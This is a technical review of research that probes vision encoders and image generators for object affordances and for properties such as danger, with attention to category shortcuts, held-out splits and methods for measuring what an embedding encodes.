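The study argues that encoders locate affordances well when they represent three-dimensional shape well. The evidence fits except for DINO, since the other five encoders rank in the same order for surface direction as for affordances.

DINO is third-best at predicting distance and fourth-best at surface direction, but it has the lowest affordance score. With DINO included, affordance scores have a rank correlation of 0.83 with surface-direction scores and 0.60 with distance scores. Six encoders ranked at random would give a correlation of 0.60 or higher about one time in eight, so the evidence linking affordance scores to distance scores is weak.

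The researchers also gave the head distances and surface directions estimated by a separate model, Metric3D v2. Encoders that lack geometry should gain the most from this. Adding surface directions raised CLIP's average by 0.061 and SigLIP's by 0.039 and lowered DINOv2's by 0.019, which fits the argument. But DINO gained the most, 0.072, although it captures geometry much better than CLIP does.

Adding surface directions to the input raised DINOv2's score for "cut" from 0.608 to 0.728, and its average fell only because grasp, scoop and support got worse. All six encoders improved on "cut". *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* suggests that DINOv2 gains nothing from surface directions because it already has all the structural information it needs, but that's doubtful for cutting. Surface directions may help to separate a flat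 blade from a rounded handle, which would explain why even the best encoder benefits.

Small differences between these scores are unreliable, so CLIP's lead of 0.003 over SigLIP is effectively a tie. Four of the six encoders scored lower with both distances and directions than with directions alone, by up to 0.031. Extra inputs shouldn't do much harm if training finds good weights, because a linear head can give an unhelpful input a weight of zero. The limit of two training passes may be part of the reason for the lower scores.

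Another test in the study compared DINOv3's vector for a patch on a mug handle with its vectors for patches in other pictures. In pictures of only ring-like shapes, all the rings matched, whatever their colour or material, but in pictures of whole objects, rings that weren't part of a cup matched much less. So the vector for a patch depends on the object it belongs to as well as on its local shape, which makes it hard to separate shape from recognition. A head that marks a blade as "cut" may be combining "thin and flat" with "part of a knife", and it could fail on a sharp edge in an unfamiliar object.

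### Evidence from an image generator

What someone can do with an object depends on both its shape and how a hand or mouth would touch it. The study calls this kind of knowledge interaction perception and looks for it in Flux, a model that generates pictures from text. While Flux generates a picture, it computes how strongly each part depends on each word of the prompt, which gives a map for each word. The map for "cut" or "hold" tends to be strongest where the hand or tool makes contact.

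To get such a map for an existing photograph, the researchers gave the photograph to Flux Kontext, the image-editing version of Flux, with a request such as "add a hand to hold the knife". They kept the map for the verb and used the edited picture only to align that map with the original. This method requires no labelled affordances or probe training.

The researchers then combined the verb's map with a map of object parts from DINOv3. They split DINOv3's features for the object into five components, picked the one that best matched the verb's map, and turned both maps into probabilities, $P_v$ for the verb and $P_g$ for the part. The combined map $F$ is

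$$\log F = 0.65 \log P_v + 0.35 \log P_g$$

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They tested it on AGD20K, a dataset with 36 kinds of action whose labels are heat maps, using types of object that the trained methods had not seen. KLD measures how far a predicted map is from the label, SIM how much they overlap, and NSS how strongly the prediction peaks in the right places.

| Method | KLD (lower is better) | SIM (higher is better) | NSS (higher is better) |
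|---|---|---|---|
| LOCATE, trained with weak labels | 1.405 | 0.372 | 1.157 |
| Cross-View-AG, trained with weak labels | 1.787 | 0.285 | 0.829 |
| Verb map alone | 1.825 | 0.271 | 1.050 |
| Verb map and DINOv3 parts | 1.493 | 0.326 | 1.090 |

The combined map scores between the two weakly trained methods on every measure, which is impressive for a method without affordance training. Replacing DINOv3 with DINOv2 hardly changes the result. The improvement over the verb map alone is good evidence that part information helps. The table has no score for the part map alone, so it doesn't show how much the verb adds.

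The prompt also supplies some of the knowledge, because it names the object and the researchers decided whether a hand, mouth or foot should do the action. Flux Kontext sometimes adds a second knife and puts the hand on that one, which makes the map useless for the original knife. In cluttered scenes, the map for a milk bottle can spread onto the kettle beside it.

When prompted for a person grasping a knife, older diffusion models often put the hand on the blade, while Flux put it on the handle. Yet the linear head found cutting surfaces fairly well in Stable Diffusion 2.1's features, with an IoU of 0.591. Evidently, features that let a probe find the blade don't guarantee that the model will draw a sensible grip.

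### Why some encoders score higher

Oneata and colleagues compared published models, which differ in training data, supervision, objective, architecture and size all at once. They acknowledge that the effects of dataset size and architecture are hard to separate. Comparing some pairs of models is still informative.

The best evidence that training data matters comes from MaxViT. The version trained on 1.3 million labelled images scored 29.0, and the version trained on 14 million scored 43.3. The larger dataset also has about 21 times as many classes, so the improvement could come from more images or from finer labels. The number of images can't explain the whole ranking, because Swin-V2 beat DINOv2 with a tenth as many. The source of the images seems to matter less, at least for CLIP. A second CLIP of the same size, trained on a different collection for the same number of examples, scored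 47.7, while the original scored 48.4.

The case for text looks strong at first, since SigLIP and CLIP lead the image encoders in the table. But they also learned from far more pictures than the others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, separated the two factors by training a CLIP and a DINO from scratch with the same architecture on the same 10 million pictures. Only the CLIP received the captions. They then fitted linear probes for object classes:

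| Probe accuracy (%) | Published CLIP | Published DINO | Matched CLIP | Matched DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, general objects | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Stanford Cars, car models | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| CUB, bird species | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |

CLIP's lead on general objects disappeared when the data were equal, but its 20-point lead on car models remained. Captions therefore seem to help distinguish similar things, but they made little difference to broad recognition. Liu and colleagues also found pairs of pictures that one encoder treats as similar and the other doesn't. CLIP tended to group pictures by the kind of object or the text in them, and DINO by colour and style.

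Judging whether an object is dangerous could take only broad recognition, as in telling a gun from a pillow, or fine distinctions, as in telling a venomous snake from a harmless one. The class accuracies don't show which matters more for the McRae×THINGS labels.

There is also evidence that an encoder can learn typical properties of objects without captions. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, removed the colour from photographs of 708 kinds of object and fitted probes to predict each object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. They tested the probes on kinds of object that weren't used in fitting. DINOv2 was the most accurate of five encoders of similar size, and CLIP didn't clearly beat the encoders trained without text. The base-sized DINOv2 got 43.8% right, compared with 14% for always choosing the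 most common colour.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to CLIP, because the version Chen and colleagues used divides a picture into 49 patches, while DINOv2 uses 256. They also warn against extending their results to other properties, including function and affordance. But the experiment shows that captions aren't necessary for learning a property the picture doesn't display.

They also found that accuracy on the grey pictures rose steadily with size within the DINOv2 family, from 41.8% for the smallest model, with 22 million parameters, to 48.0% for the largest, with 1.1 billion. In the McRae×THINGS study, size doesn't explain much of the ranking. The largest image encoder, from Qwen2.5-VL, has 669 million parameters and scored 46.8, slightly less than Swin-V2, which has 197 million.

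MaxViT did 3.7 points worse than Swin-V2 after training on the same 14 million images, probably because of a difference in something like architecture or training settings. Oneata and colleagues suggest that class labels may be harmful, but Swin-V2 probably learned from labels too. The Hugging Face page for the smaller version that Chen and colleagues probed, *swinv2 base patch4 window12 192 22k*, supports this, since it includes instructions for sorting a picture into one of the 21,000 ImageNet classes.

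The training objective could matter too. ViT-MAE and DINOv2 are the same size and both learn without labels, but ViT-MAE reconstructs missing pixels and scores 8.9 points lower. It also trained on about a hundredth as much data. Oneata and colleagues probed only the last layer, which may also have put ViT-MAE at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues found that its accuracy on usual colours dropped in its final layers, possibly because those layers specialise in reconstruction.

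A researcher could test the effect of captions directly by fitting the 278 McRae×THINGS probes and the UMD head to both matched encoders. Liu and colleagues have published their code, and training took three days on four graphics processors. If the matched CLIP did better on "is dangerous", the captions would be the likely reason. If it also did worse at finding the blade, that would suggest a trade-off between encoding what an object is and how its parts are arranged.

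## Telling whether the probe reads the property or something correlated with it

A probe for "tastes good" can succeed by detecting food, and a probe for "is dangerous" by detecting guns, blades and large carnivores. Holding out whole concepts doesn't prevent this, because a held-out shotgun still looks like the rifles the probe was fitted on. Subtracting a guesser's score doesn't prevent it either, because a probe that only detects weapons would still score higher than the guesser.

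### How closely the scores follow the categories

Oneata and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by comparing properties. The THINGS concepts are sorted into broad supercategories such as animal, food and weapon. For each property, the researchers calculated what share of the concepts that have it belong to a single supercategory. The share is high for "eats grass", which is true only of animals, and should be much lower for "made of wood", which is true of furniture, tools and toys. The researchers then correlated this share with the probe's selectivity across properties.

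The correlation was 0.594 for CLIP's image encoder (the highest of the 17 models), 0.545 for Swin-V2 and 0.339 for the untrained SigLIP. Based on the squared correlations, the share accounts for about 35% of the variation in CLIP's scores across properties, 30% for Swin-V2 and 11% for the untrained encoder.

Probes that detect only categories would produce this pattern, but so would probes that read the properties. Things with beaks look more alike than things with handles, so beaks are easier to detect by any method. The untrained encoder's scores also follow categories to some extent, although it hasn't learned any, perhaps because photographs of animals share fur and grass. A correlation across all the properties also doesn't show how the probe for any one property, including danger, works.

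The share also measures something different from what Oneata and colleagues intended. They describe it as the extent to which predicting the supercategory would give high precision, but it is the recall of that prediction. Suppose 100 concepts taste sweet and all of them are among 300 foods, so the share is 100%. A probe that answers "yes" to every food finds all 100 sweet things and raises 200 false alarms. Its precision is only one in three, and

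$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 100}{2 \times 100 + 200} = 0.50$$

Guessing would score 5.4 out of 100, so this food detector has a selectivity of 44.6. The detector can't distinguish a plum from a cabbage, yet its selectivity is about the same as DINOv2's average over all properties.

These counts are invented, but anyone with the published table could do the same calculation with the real ones and see whether Swin-V2's 72.9 on "tastes sweet" beats the score of a detector that only recognizes food. For danger, the equivalent is a detector that labels every object as dangerous if it belongs to a supercategory whose members are mostly dangerous. CLIP's 44.8 on "is dangerous" is hard to interpret without that detector's score.

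### Tigers and firearms against zebras

Sommerauer and Fokkens ran into this problem earlier with word embeddings. They wanted to know whether word vectors encode danger itself or only the general similarity between words. They used 300-dimensional vectors that a small network had learned from Google News articles by predicting the words around each word.

To fix this, they chose the examples so that categories alone wouldn't give the answer. They had first generated negative examples by logic. For instance, food doesn't have wheels, so every food became a negative example for "has wheels". But most of the resulting negatives were foods, animals and plants, so a classifier could score well just by recognising vehicles. They then looked for negatives that resemble the positives, such as a sledge for "has wheels", and had online workers judge them. For danger, the positives included rhinoceroses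 and real weapons, while the negatives included zebras and imitation pistols.

The full set had 177 dangerous and 104 harmless words. A smaller set of 131 dangerous and 84 harmless words used only the workers' judgements, so the harmless words were spread more evenly over categories. Sommerauer and Fokkens fitted a logistic regression and a small neural network with 100 hidden units, leaving out one word at a time and testing on it.

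They compared these classifiers with a method that uses only overall similarity: it averages the vectors of the known dangerous words and labels the $n$ words nearest that average as dangerous. They tried values of $n$ from 100 to 1,000 and kept the best. If a property follows overall similarity, this method should do about as well as the classifiers, so if the classifiers do much better, the vectors must contain something more specific.

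| F1 for "is dangerous" | Full set | Workers' judgements only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the average dangerous word | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Neural network (two runs) | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| Always "dangerous" (calculated) | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The gap of 0.30 on the full set is not decisive, because the similarity method is a weak baseline. It scores below a rule that labels everything dangerous. It has only one centre, so it can find only one cluster of similar words, and in practice it found mostly weapons and no animals. A logistic regression can add up several clues, so it could combine a weapon detector, a predator detector and a drug detector. The gap therefore rules out a single category as the explanation, but the regression could still be relying on several categories.

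The results for individual words are better evidence that the classifiers did not just learn a list of dangerous categories. The classifiers marked the rhinoceros as dangerous and the giraffe and zebra as harmless, though all three are large African plant-eaters. The neural network correctly marked an imitation pistol and handgun as harmless. All the classifiers also recognised meth, cocaine and oxycodone, which lie far from the average dangerous word. An "animal" detector or a "gun" detector would get several of these wrong. But the researchers selected these examples and did not count how often the classifiers got such close pairs right.

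The choice of negative examples can strongly affect a probe's score. Sommerauer and Fokkens also tested "made of wood", a property they had predicted word vectors would not capture, but the logistic regression scored 0.84. They attributed this to the negatives, many of which were animals and foods. A classifier can separate chairs from animals without using any information about wood.

### Holding out a whole category of pictures

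For images, a stricter test puts all the concepts in a supercategory in either the training set or the test set. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2025) did this with McRae×THINGS, using 53 supercategories. For example, a probe that learns "has 4 legs" from dogs and other mammals has to recognise it in chairs.

They also tried milder splits. In one, they used GPT-4o to find near-identical concepts, such as cup and mug, and kept each such group together in training or testing. These made up only 12% of the concepts, and this split hardly changed the scores. In another, an algorithm grouped concepts with similar embeddings into 100 clusters, and each cluster went entirely into training or testing. The table gives the average selectivity over 211 properties.

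| Encoder | Random split | Clusters held out | Supercategories held out | Share of random-split score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 45.0 | 39.9 | 32.1 | 71% |
| CLIP | 43.6 | 38.6 | 33.2 | 76% |
| Swin-V2 | 43.2 | 34.3 | 25.1 | 58% |
| DINOv3 | 40.0 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 68% |

Selectivity falls by about a quarter to two fifths when the probe is tested on categories absent from its training data. The rest remains, so these encoders carry some information about properties across very different kinds of object. The correlation between a property's score and its share in one supercategory fell from 0.37 to 0.06 when supercategories were held out, and to 0.12 when clusters were held out.

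Swin-V2 loses the most in both the cluster split and the supercategory split. The loss in the cluster split could be because Fircă and colleagues built the clusters from Swin-V2's own embeddings, which separates exactly the concepts that Swin-V2 represents as similar. The supercategory split doesn't use those embeddings. The loss there would make sense if Swin-V2 was trained on class labels, as it probably was, because such training rewards an encoder for grouping objects by kind. Fircă and colleagues, however, list it as trained on images alone.

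The averages could be too high or too low. The researchers dropped 66 of the 277 original properties because they couldn't divide them suitably between training and test sets, for instance when nearly all the positives were in one supercategory. A category shortcut is most likely for those properties, so the true loss may be larger. For some properties, they also enlarged the test set from 20% of the concepts to as much as 50%, which left less training data. Probes trained on less data do worse whether or not they use a shortcut, so part of the measured loss may be unrelated to categories.

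The averages also don't show how much the score for "is dangerous" drops when a whole category is left out of training. To measure this, a researcher could fit the danger probe without any weapons and test it on weapons mixed with new harmless objects, then do the same for animals, tools and so on. Each run needs a control because leaving out a category also reduces the number of positive examples. If 90 of the 299 dangerous concepts were weapons, the probe would have 30% fewer positive examples, which would lower its score by itself. A fair control would train on the same reduced number of dangerous concepts, including some weapons.

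A low score on the held-out category would still be ambiguous. It could mean that the probe was detecting familiar categories, or that danger is really several properties with one name. Guns and venomous snakes, for example, may have nothing visible in common, and a person who had learned what "dangerous" means only from pictures of weapons would have no way of knowing that a certain mushroom is poisonous.

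### Comparing objects within a category

The rhinoceros and the zebra suggest another design, which avoids this ambiguity. The researcher fits the danger probe as usual but compares its outputs only within one supercategory. If the test set contains $n_d$ dangerous animals and $n_h$ harmless ones, and $s$ is the probe's sum for each, the score is the share of all dangerous–harmless pairs that the probe puts in the right order:

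$$A = \frac{1}{n_d\, n_h} \sum_{i=1}^{n_d} \sum_{j=1}^{n_h} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

A probe that detects only "animal" would not consistently score a tiger above a rabbit, so when given pairs of one dangerous and one harmless animal, it ranks about half of them correctly. Forty dangerous and 140 harmless animals make 5,600 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent because each animal appears in many of them.

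A probe could also take shortcuts on this test, such as ranking animals by size, which would get most pairs right. The most useful animals for testing are therefore large harmless ones, such as a giraffe, and small dangerous ones, such as a scorpion. Among tools, a researcher would want blunt objects that look sharp.

Instead of choosing the objects, a researcher can give the probe the category and measure what the embedding adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced a method for language models that would work here. They fit one probe to a baseline $B$ joined to the embedding $f$, and another to the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, and subtract the performance of one from the other:

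$$\text{Perf}([B; f]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

For danger, $B$ could be a list of 53 numbers with a 1 for the concept's supercategory and 0s everywhere else. The probe without the embedding can then learn, at most, how dangerous each supercategory is on average.

Comparing the scores of two separate probes, one on the embedding and one on the category, can miss information that only the embedding contains. An embedding can predict danger worse than the category overall and still contain something the category lacks. Imagine an encoder that registers only exceptions, such as toy guns and venomous fish. A probe on that embedding alone would do badly, because most objects are about as dangerous as their category suggests. A probe on the embedding and category together would correct the cases that the category alone gets wrong.

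Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits, as the reduction in uncertainty that a probe can achieve. Before looking at anything, the uncertainty about whether a THINGS concept is dangerous is

$$-0.161 \log_2 0.161 - 0.839 \log_2 0.839 \approx 0.64 \text{ bits}$$

If knowing the supercategory cut the uncertainty about the label to 0.40 bits (an invented figure) and adding the embedding cut it to 0.30, the embedding would contribute 0.10 bits beyond the category. Hewitt and colleagues used each word's context-free vector as the baseline and measured what later layers of the language model ELMo add about parts of speech. Simply subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so the drop between layers was about half as large as subtraction suggested.

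The result for danger would depend on how fine the baseline's categories are. If the baseline uses the label "animal", recognising a snake counts as a contribution of the embedding, but it would count for less if the label were "reptile". If the baseline used the concept itself, the embedding could add nothing, because each concept in McRae×THINGS has exactly one danger label.

### Removing the visible evidence

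A researcher can also edit the pictures so that the property is no longer visible and check whether the probe still finds it. Colour suits this test well because software can remove it without changing the object's shape. In their study of objects' usual colours, Chen and colleagues used this test to separate a model's stored information that bananas are yellow from its response to yellow pixels.

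The 708 classes come from an existing collection of objects with typical colours and from entries in Wikidata, a public database, that list a single colour. Most of the Wikidata entries were Pokémon characters, so these were limited to 50. The colours were sorted into ten groups, and each class has up to five pictures. White is the most common colour, with 99 classes, so always answering "white" is right 13.98% of the time.

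Turning a picture grey doesn't remove every clue to colour, since a banana still comes out lighter than an aubergine. So Chen and colleagues also applied histogram equalisation, which spreads each picture's brightness values over the full range. They tested every colour probe on classes it hadn't been trained on.

| DINOv2 size | Full colour | Grey | Grey, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (22 million parameters) | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
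| Base (86 million) | 77.0% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| Large (304 million) | 79.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| Giant (1.1 billion) | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

For the giant model, DINOv2-g, accuracy falls from 80.6% on full-colour pictures to 48.0% on grey ones, which is still more than three times the baseline. The probe on full-colour pictures must have been relying heavily on the pixels. Without the grey pictures, researchers could have mistaken all of its success for knowledge about objects.

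To check that turning pictures grey had removed all trace of their colour, Chen and colleagues used pictures in which earlier researchers had recoloured the objects, for example making a strawberry blue. They turned these pictures grey, then fitted one probe for the new colour and another for the object's usual colour. The probe for the new colour stayed close to its baseline. The probe for the usual colour did about as well on the recoloured pictures as on the originals, so it was reading the colour such objects usually have rather than colour left over from the picture.

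Next they tested whether the colour comes from recognising the object. They fitted a probe to name each object from the grey pictures, and checked whether the colour probe's prediction matched the usual colour of the object named, even when that name was wrong. In the later layers of four of the five encoders, it matched for roughly 55% to 65% of the objects. The colour probes were right about the actual object at most 43.8% of the time. So for at least one object in ten, the colour prediction was wrong for the real object but right for the incorrectly named one, as would happen if a lemon were named a lime and predicted to be green.

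Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoders link colour to the object's identity. But the colour probe, which never trained on lemons, could simply have assigned them the colour of the most similar class in its training data, such as limes, if it included them. Holding out single classes doesn't solve this problem, which also arose with rifles and shotguns. Repeating the study with whole groups held out, such as all citrus fruit or all Pokémon, would show how much of the 48.0% depends on similar classes.

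### What VLM training does to the encoder

Chen and colleagues also compared image encoders before and after they became part of a VLM, again with equalised grey pictures. In the table, "before" and "after" refer to the image encoder, and the last two columns show results from the best layer of the VLM's language model.

| Encoder and VLM | Colour before | Colour after | Object before | Object after | Colour, language model | Object, language model |
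|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Molmo | 43.9% | 36.8% | 65.0% | 26.2% | 42.7% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, mPLUG-Owl | 43.0% | 30.8% | 64.4% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 57.5% |
| SigLIP, PaliGemma | 43.3% | 42.9% | 73.3% | 71.5% | 43.2% | 69.9% |

After VLM training, a linear probe can no longer read most of the object information in mPLUG-Owl's image encoder, but it can read most of that information again later in the model. Probing only the encoder would therefore make it look as if training had destroyed the information. The researchers traced most of the recovery in naming objects to the small network that passes the image features to the language model. They think training changed the format of the information without removing it. PaliGemma's encoder hardly changed, so VLM training doesn't always have this effect.

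A probe for danger could mislead in the same way. If its score fell after VLM training, the researcher would need to probe the later stages before concluding that the model had lost information about danger.

The models' answers did not reliably show what the probes could read. When asked for the object's typical colour in the real world, Molmo was right 44.5% of the time, mPLUG-Owl 25.6% and PaliGemma 4.1%, although the probes on their language models all scored between 40% and 44%. When asked what colour the object in the grey picture was, none of the three was right more than 23.4% of the time.

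### What to remove for danger

No filter removes danger from an image the way a grey filter removes colour. The closest test for a knife would be to cover the blade with a sheath or a blank patch, hiding the evidence of sharpness. If the probe still classifies the knife as dangerous, it is relying on the rest of the object or on the surroundings, such as a chopping board. Masking everything except the knife would then show whether it was relying on the surroundings.

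The probe can be tested on pictures of objects that are more or less dangerous than is usual for their class. A rubber training knife looks like a knife but can't cut, while a broken drinking glass belongs to a harmless class but can cut badly. If the probe follows the class in both cases, its output reflects how dangerous objects of that kind usually are. The rubber knife might well fool a person too, so human answers to the same pictures would be a fairer standard than the true label.

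### Is it a fault to infer danger from identity?

Oneata and colleagues treat the link between property and category as a possible confound, whereas Chen and colleagues treat the link between usual colour and identity as part of the question. A usual colour belongs to a kind of object, so the only way to know the usual colour of a grey banana is to recognise it as a banana. It is therefore hard to object that the encoder "only" recognised the banana. "Is dangerous" in McRae×THINGS is also a label on kinds of object, and people judge most dangers by recognising the object, as when they keep away from a gun without examining its mechanism.

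A probe's knowledge of which objects are dangerous may come from its training labels rather than from the encoder. Suppose an encoder has learned to tell guns from pillows but nothing about what either can do. If a researcher trains a probe on labels that mark guns as dangerous, the probe will classify guns as dangerous, even though that information came only from the labels.

Testing on new concepts answers part of this objection. If an encoder recognised all 1,854 concepts perfectly but gave each one an unrelated direction, a probe fitted on 1,483 of them could only guess about the other 371. For the probe to succeed on new concepts, the encoder must also represent some dangerous kinds as similar to each other. That similarity has little to do with danger if it is only between close relatives, such as rifles and shotguns. A similarity between rifles and scorpions would be hard to explain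 any other way. The supercategory split therefore keeps close relatives of the test concepts out of the training set.

The colour study also contains some evidence that a probe can read a property from an encoder where it mostly can't read identity. In mPLUG-Owl's image encoder, the naming probe got only 7.0% right, but the colour probe got 30.8%, more than twice its baseline. The colour probe could still rely partly on identity, because 7.0% is far above chance with 708 classes, and the encoder may still separate broad groups such as flowers and birds.

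Whether it is a fault for a probe to infer a property such as danger from an object's identity depends on what the probe is for. Recognising shears and weedkiller is the right way to warn a parent about the contents of a shed, and it doesn't matter where the knowledge comes from. But a score from a random split is weak evidence that an encoder learned about danger from pictures. The problem is hardest for a robot that meets a tool it has never seen, because it can't infer anything from the tool's identity.

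### A readable property can be a minor one

Even a property that passes all these tests may be a small part of what an encoder represents. A probe can read the property from a single direction, and its score doesn't show how prominent that direction is. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that, in principle, such a direction can exist in a network that has learned nothing.

Their argument concerns random features, which are fixed formulas applied to the picture with settings drawn at random. With enough of them, some weighted sum comes close to any reasonably smooth function of the picture. Suppose there are $k$ properties, no feature exceeds $K$ in size, and $R$ limits how complicated each property is as a function of the picture. Then weights with a squared error of at most $\epsilon$ exist, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of features reaches

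$$d = \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\, \delta}$$

For one property with $K = 1$, $R = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 20,000 features, and no training is necessary.

For danger, this result is more a warning than an explanation of the published scores. Changing only the label on a bottle can change the pictured product from softener to bleach, so danger is probably a very complicated function of the pixels, and $R$ would be enormous. The result also guarantees only that good weights exist, not that a fitting procedure can find them from 1,483 labelled concepts. In practice, untrained encoders do much worse than trained ones on McRae×THINGS.

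In a small simulation with only two properties to recover, though, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. The probe did no better on a trained network, but the trained network's embeddings lay close to a flat plane whose two directions were the two properties. In the untrained network, the properties were a small part of a large curved surface.

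### Reverse predictivity, spectral concentration and transfer

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measurements to tell these situations apart. Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the embedding $f$ from the properties $z$. If $\hat{f}(z)$ is the best linear prediction and $\bar{f}$ is the average embedding, the score is

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \hat{f}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \bar{f}\rVert^2}$$

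This is the share of all the variation between embeddings that the properties account for. For a single yes-or-no property that is true of a share $p$ of the concepts, it works out to

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \bar{f}\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average embeddings of dangerous and harmless concepts. With $p = 0.161$, suppose the two averages are half as far apart as a typical embedding is from the overall average. The score is then $0.135 \times 0.25$, or about 0.034.

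The score for a single property has a ceiling, which is the share of the embedding's variation that lies along its most variable direction. If that share is 10%, the ceiling is 0.10, and danger's score of 0.034 is about a third of it. For several properties together, the ceiling is the share held by the same number of the most variable directions, or by fewer directions if some of the properties are redundant. Kutluozen and colleagues report scores as a fraction of this ceiling to compare encoders.

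Spectral concentration measures how well the properties line up with the directions in which the embedding varies most. It uses as many of these directions as there are independent properties, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each direction's variance that the properties explain. A score near 1 means that these directions are close to linear functions of the properties.

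The transfer test fits a probe on pictures in one visual style and applies it to pictures in another. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes set under water and 10,000 set in the Wild West, with the positions of four people and two animals encoded the same way in both. If the encoder represents position independently of visual style, the same probe weights should work on both sets.

The table gives the results for the CLS token of DINOv3, for twelve position values averaged over the two styles. The researchers chose each probe's penalty by cross-validation.

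| Measurement | Trained DINOv3 | Untrained DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe ($R^2$) | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.188 | 0.023 |
| Fraction of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The untrained encoder scores nearly three quarters as high as the trained one with the ordinary probe, but only an eighth as high on reverse predictivity. Training clearly made position a bigger part of the embedding, but the trained encoder still reaches less than a third of the ceiling, so position is far from being the embedding's main content.

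All six trained transformers in the study, including DINOv2 and CLIP, had higher reverse predictivity than their untrained versions on these scenes. The transfer results were less uniform. In the other style, the correlation was 0.34 for trained CLIP and 0.31 for untrained CLIP, so this test shows little effect of training for that model. Correlation is also a lenient measure here because it ignores errors of scale. The DINOv3 probe made very large errors in the other style when its outputs were not rescaled.

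On 20,000 photographs of faces, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, trained DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, while untrained versions reached 7% to 11%. These attributes are closer in form to "is dangerous" than positions are, but most of them are visible in the picture.

An encoder can score high without having learned anything. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, the untrained DINOv3 had a reverse predictivity of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. In pictures that simple, position and size account for much of the difference between images, so even features that stay close to the pixels score well. Changing how the researchers represented the properties as numbers also reversed which encoder scored higher in two of six comparisons on similarly simple pictures.

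Reverse predictivity can be low even when the encoder represents the property. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent numbers with equal variance, and one of them matches danger exactly. An ordinary probe would read danger perfectly, yet reverse predictivity would be 1/768, or 0.13%. It would also be low if the encoder represented the property along a curve, or along a direction that matters for only a few pictures. Positions were decoded more accurately from larger versions of DINOv3, but reverse predictivity was lower (0.169 for the large one, 0.257 for the small), perhaps because the larger versions also represent more other things.

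The transfer test is probably the most useful of the three for danger, because it doesn't depend on how much of the embedding danger takes up. A researcher could fit the probe on THINGS photographs and test it on line drawings of new concepts. The drawings have no metallic shine, fur or kitchen backgrounds, so a probe that relied on any of these should fail. Holding out weapons as well would stop the probe from relying on similar shapes, but a failure would then be hard to diagnose without running each test separately.

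## Probing for hazards that depend on the scene

Labels on object classes can't record a hazard like the pan handle over the edge of the stove, however many classes there are. A rule based only on which objects are present gives the same answer whether the handle points outward or inward, so it gets exactly one of the two pictures right. On a test set of such pairs, it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

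Each picture therefore needs its own label, and the probe needs one vector per picture instead of one average per concept. The encoder also has to represent how the objects relate, not just where each one is. Suppose an embedding contains only the positions of a child and a hot stove along a wall, in metres. In two pictures they are close together, both at 2 or both at 8. In two others they are far apart, with one at 2 and the other at 8, either way round. If a linear probe gives the positions weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, its scores for the two close pictures add up to $10w_1 + 10w_2$, and so do its scores for the two distant ones. Because the totals are equal, no linear probe can put both close pictures above a threshold and both distant ones below it. The accurate position probes that Kutluozen and colleagues fitted to DINOv3 therefore don't show that a probe could read a hazard of this kind.

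### Labelling pictures instead of objects

*General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as a violation of a written safety rule. Its dataset, CompliVision, has 3,006 photographs of traffic, construction sites and warehouses, and 54 rules taken mainly from workplace regulations and road law. Annotators compared each photograph with five groups of rules and marked each group as complied with, violated or not applicable. Crossing a road can therefore get different labels depending on the traffic signal.

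Written rules are easier to check and update than a rater's sense of danger, but the dataset would need some changes before it could test a probe for how objects are arranged. About 60% of its 15,030 labels are "not applicable", and an encoder can often get these right by recognising that there is no ladder or forklift in the picture. A fairer test would use only the 5,960 cases where the rule applies, of which 40% are violations. Ng and colleagues also removed clauses with words such as "except" and "unless" to make the rules unambiguous, but these clauses often give the conditions that make an action safe. The photographs come from keyword searches of stock libraries, so the safe and unsafe ones can differ in many ways besides the violation.

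### Danger and oddity

Dangerous arrangements often look odd too, like a ladder standing in a bathtub, so a hazard probe may be detecting oddity instead. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) made a dataset of 610 generated pictures, each labeled separately as hazardous or not and as odd or not. Of these, 213 are neither, 113 are only odd, 111 are only hazardous, and 173 are both.

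They defined a hazard as a source of potential physical harm under normal interaction conditions, based on the definition used by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The word "normal" matters for a kitchen knife, which rarely injures anyone who uses it as intended. An anomaly is something that violates expectations about where things belong, how they are arranged or what they are used for.

The researchers labelled the pictures independently and then discussed them to reach agreement. They excluded any picture they couldn't agree on, so the scores don't cover the most ambiguous scenes. They agreed less often about oddity than about danger. They also acknowledge that the labels come from a few people who are not safety experts.

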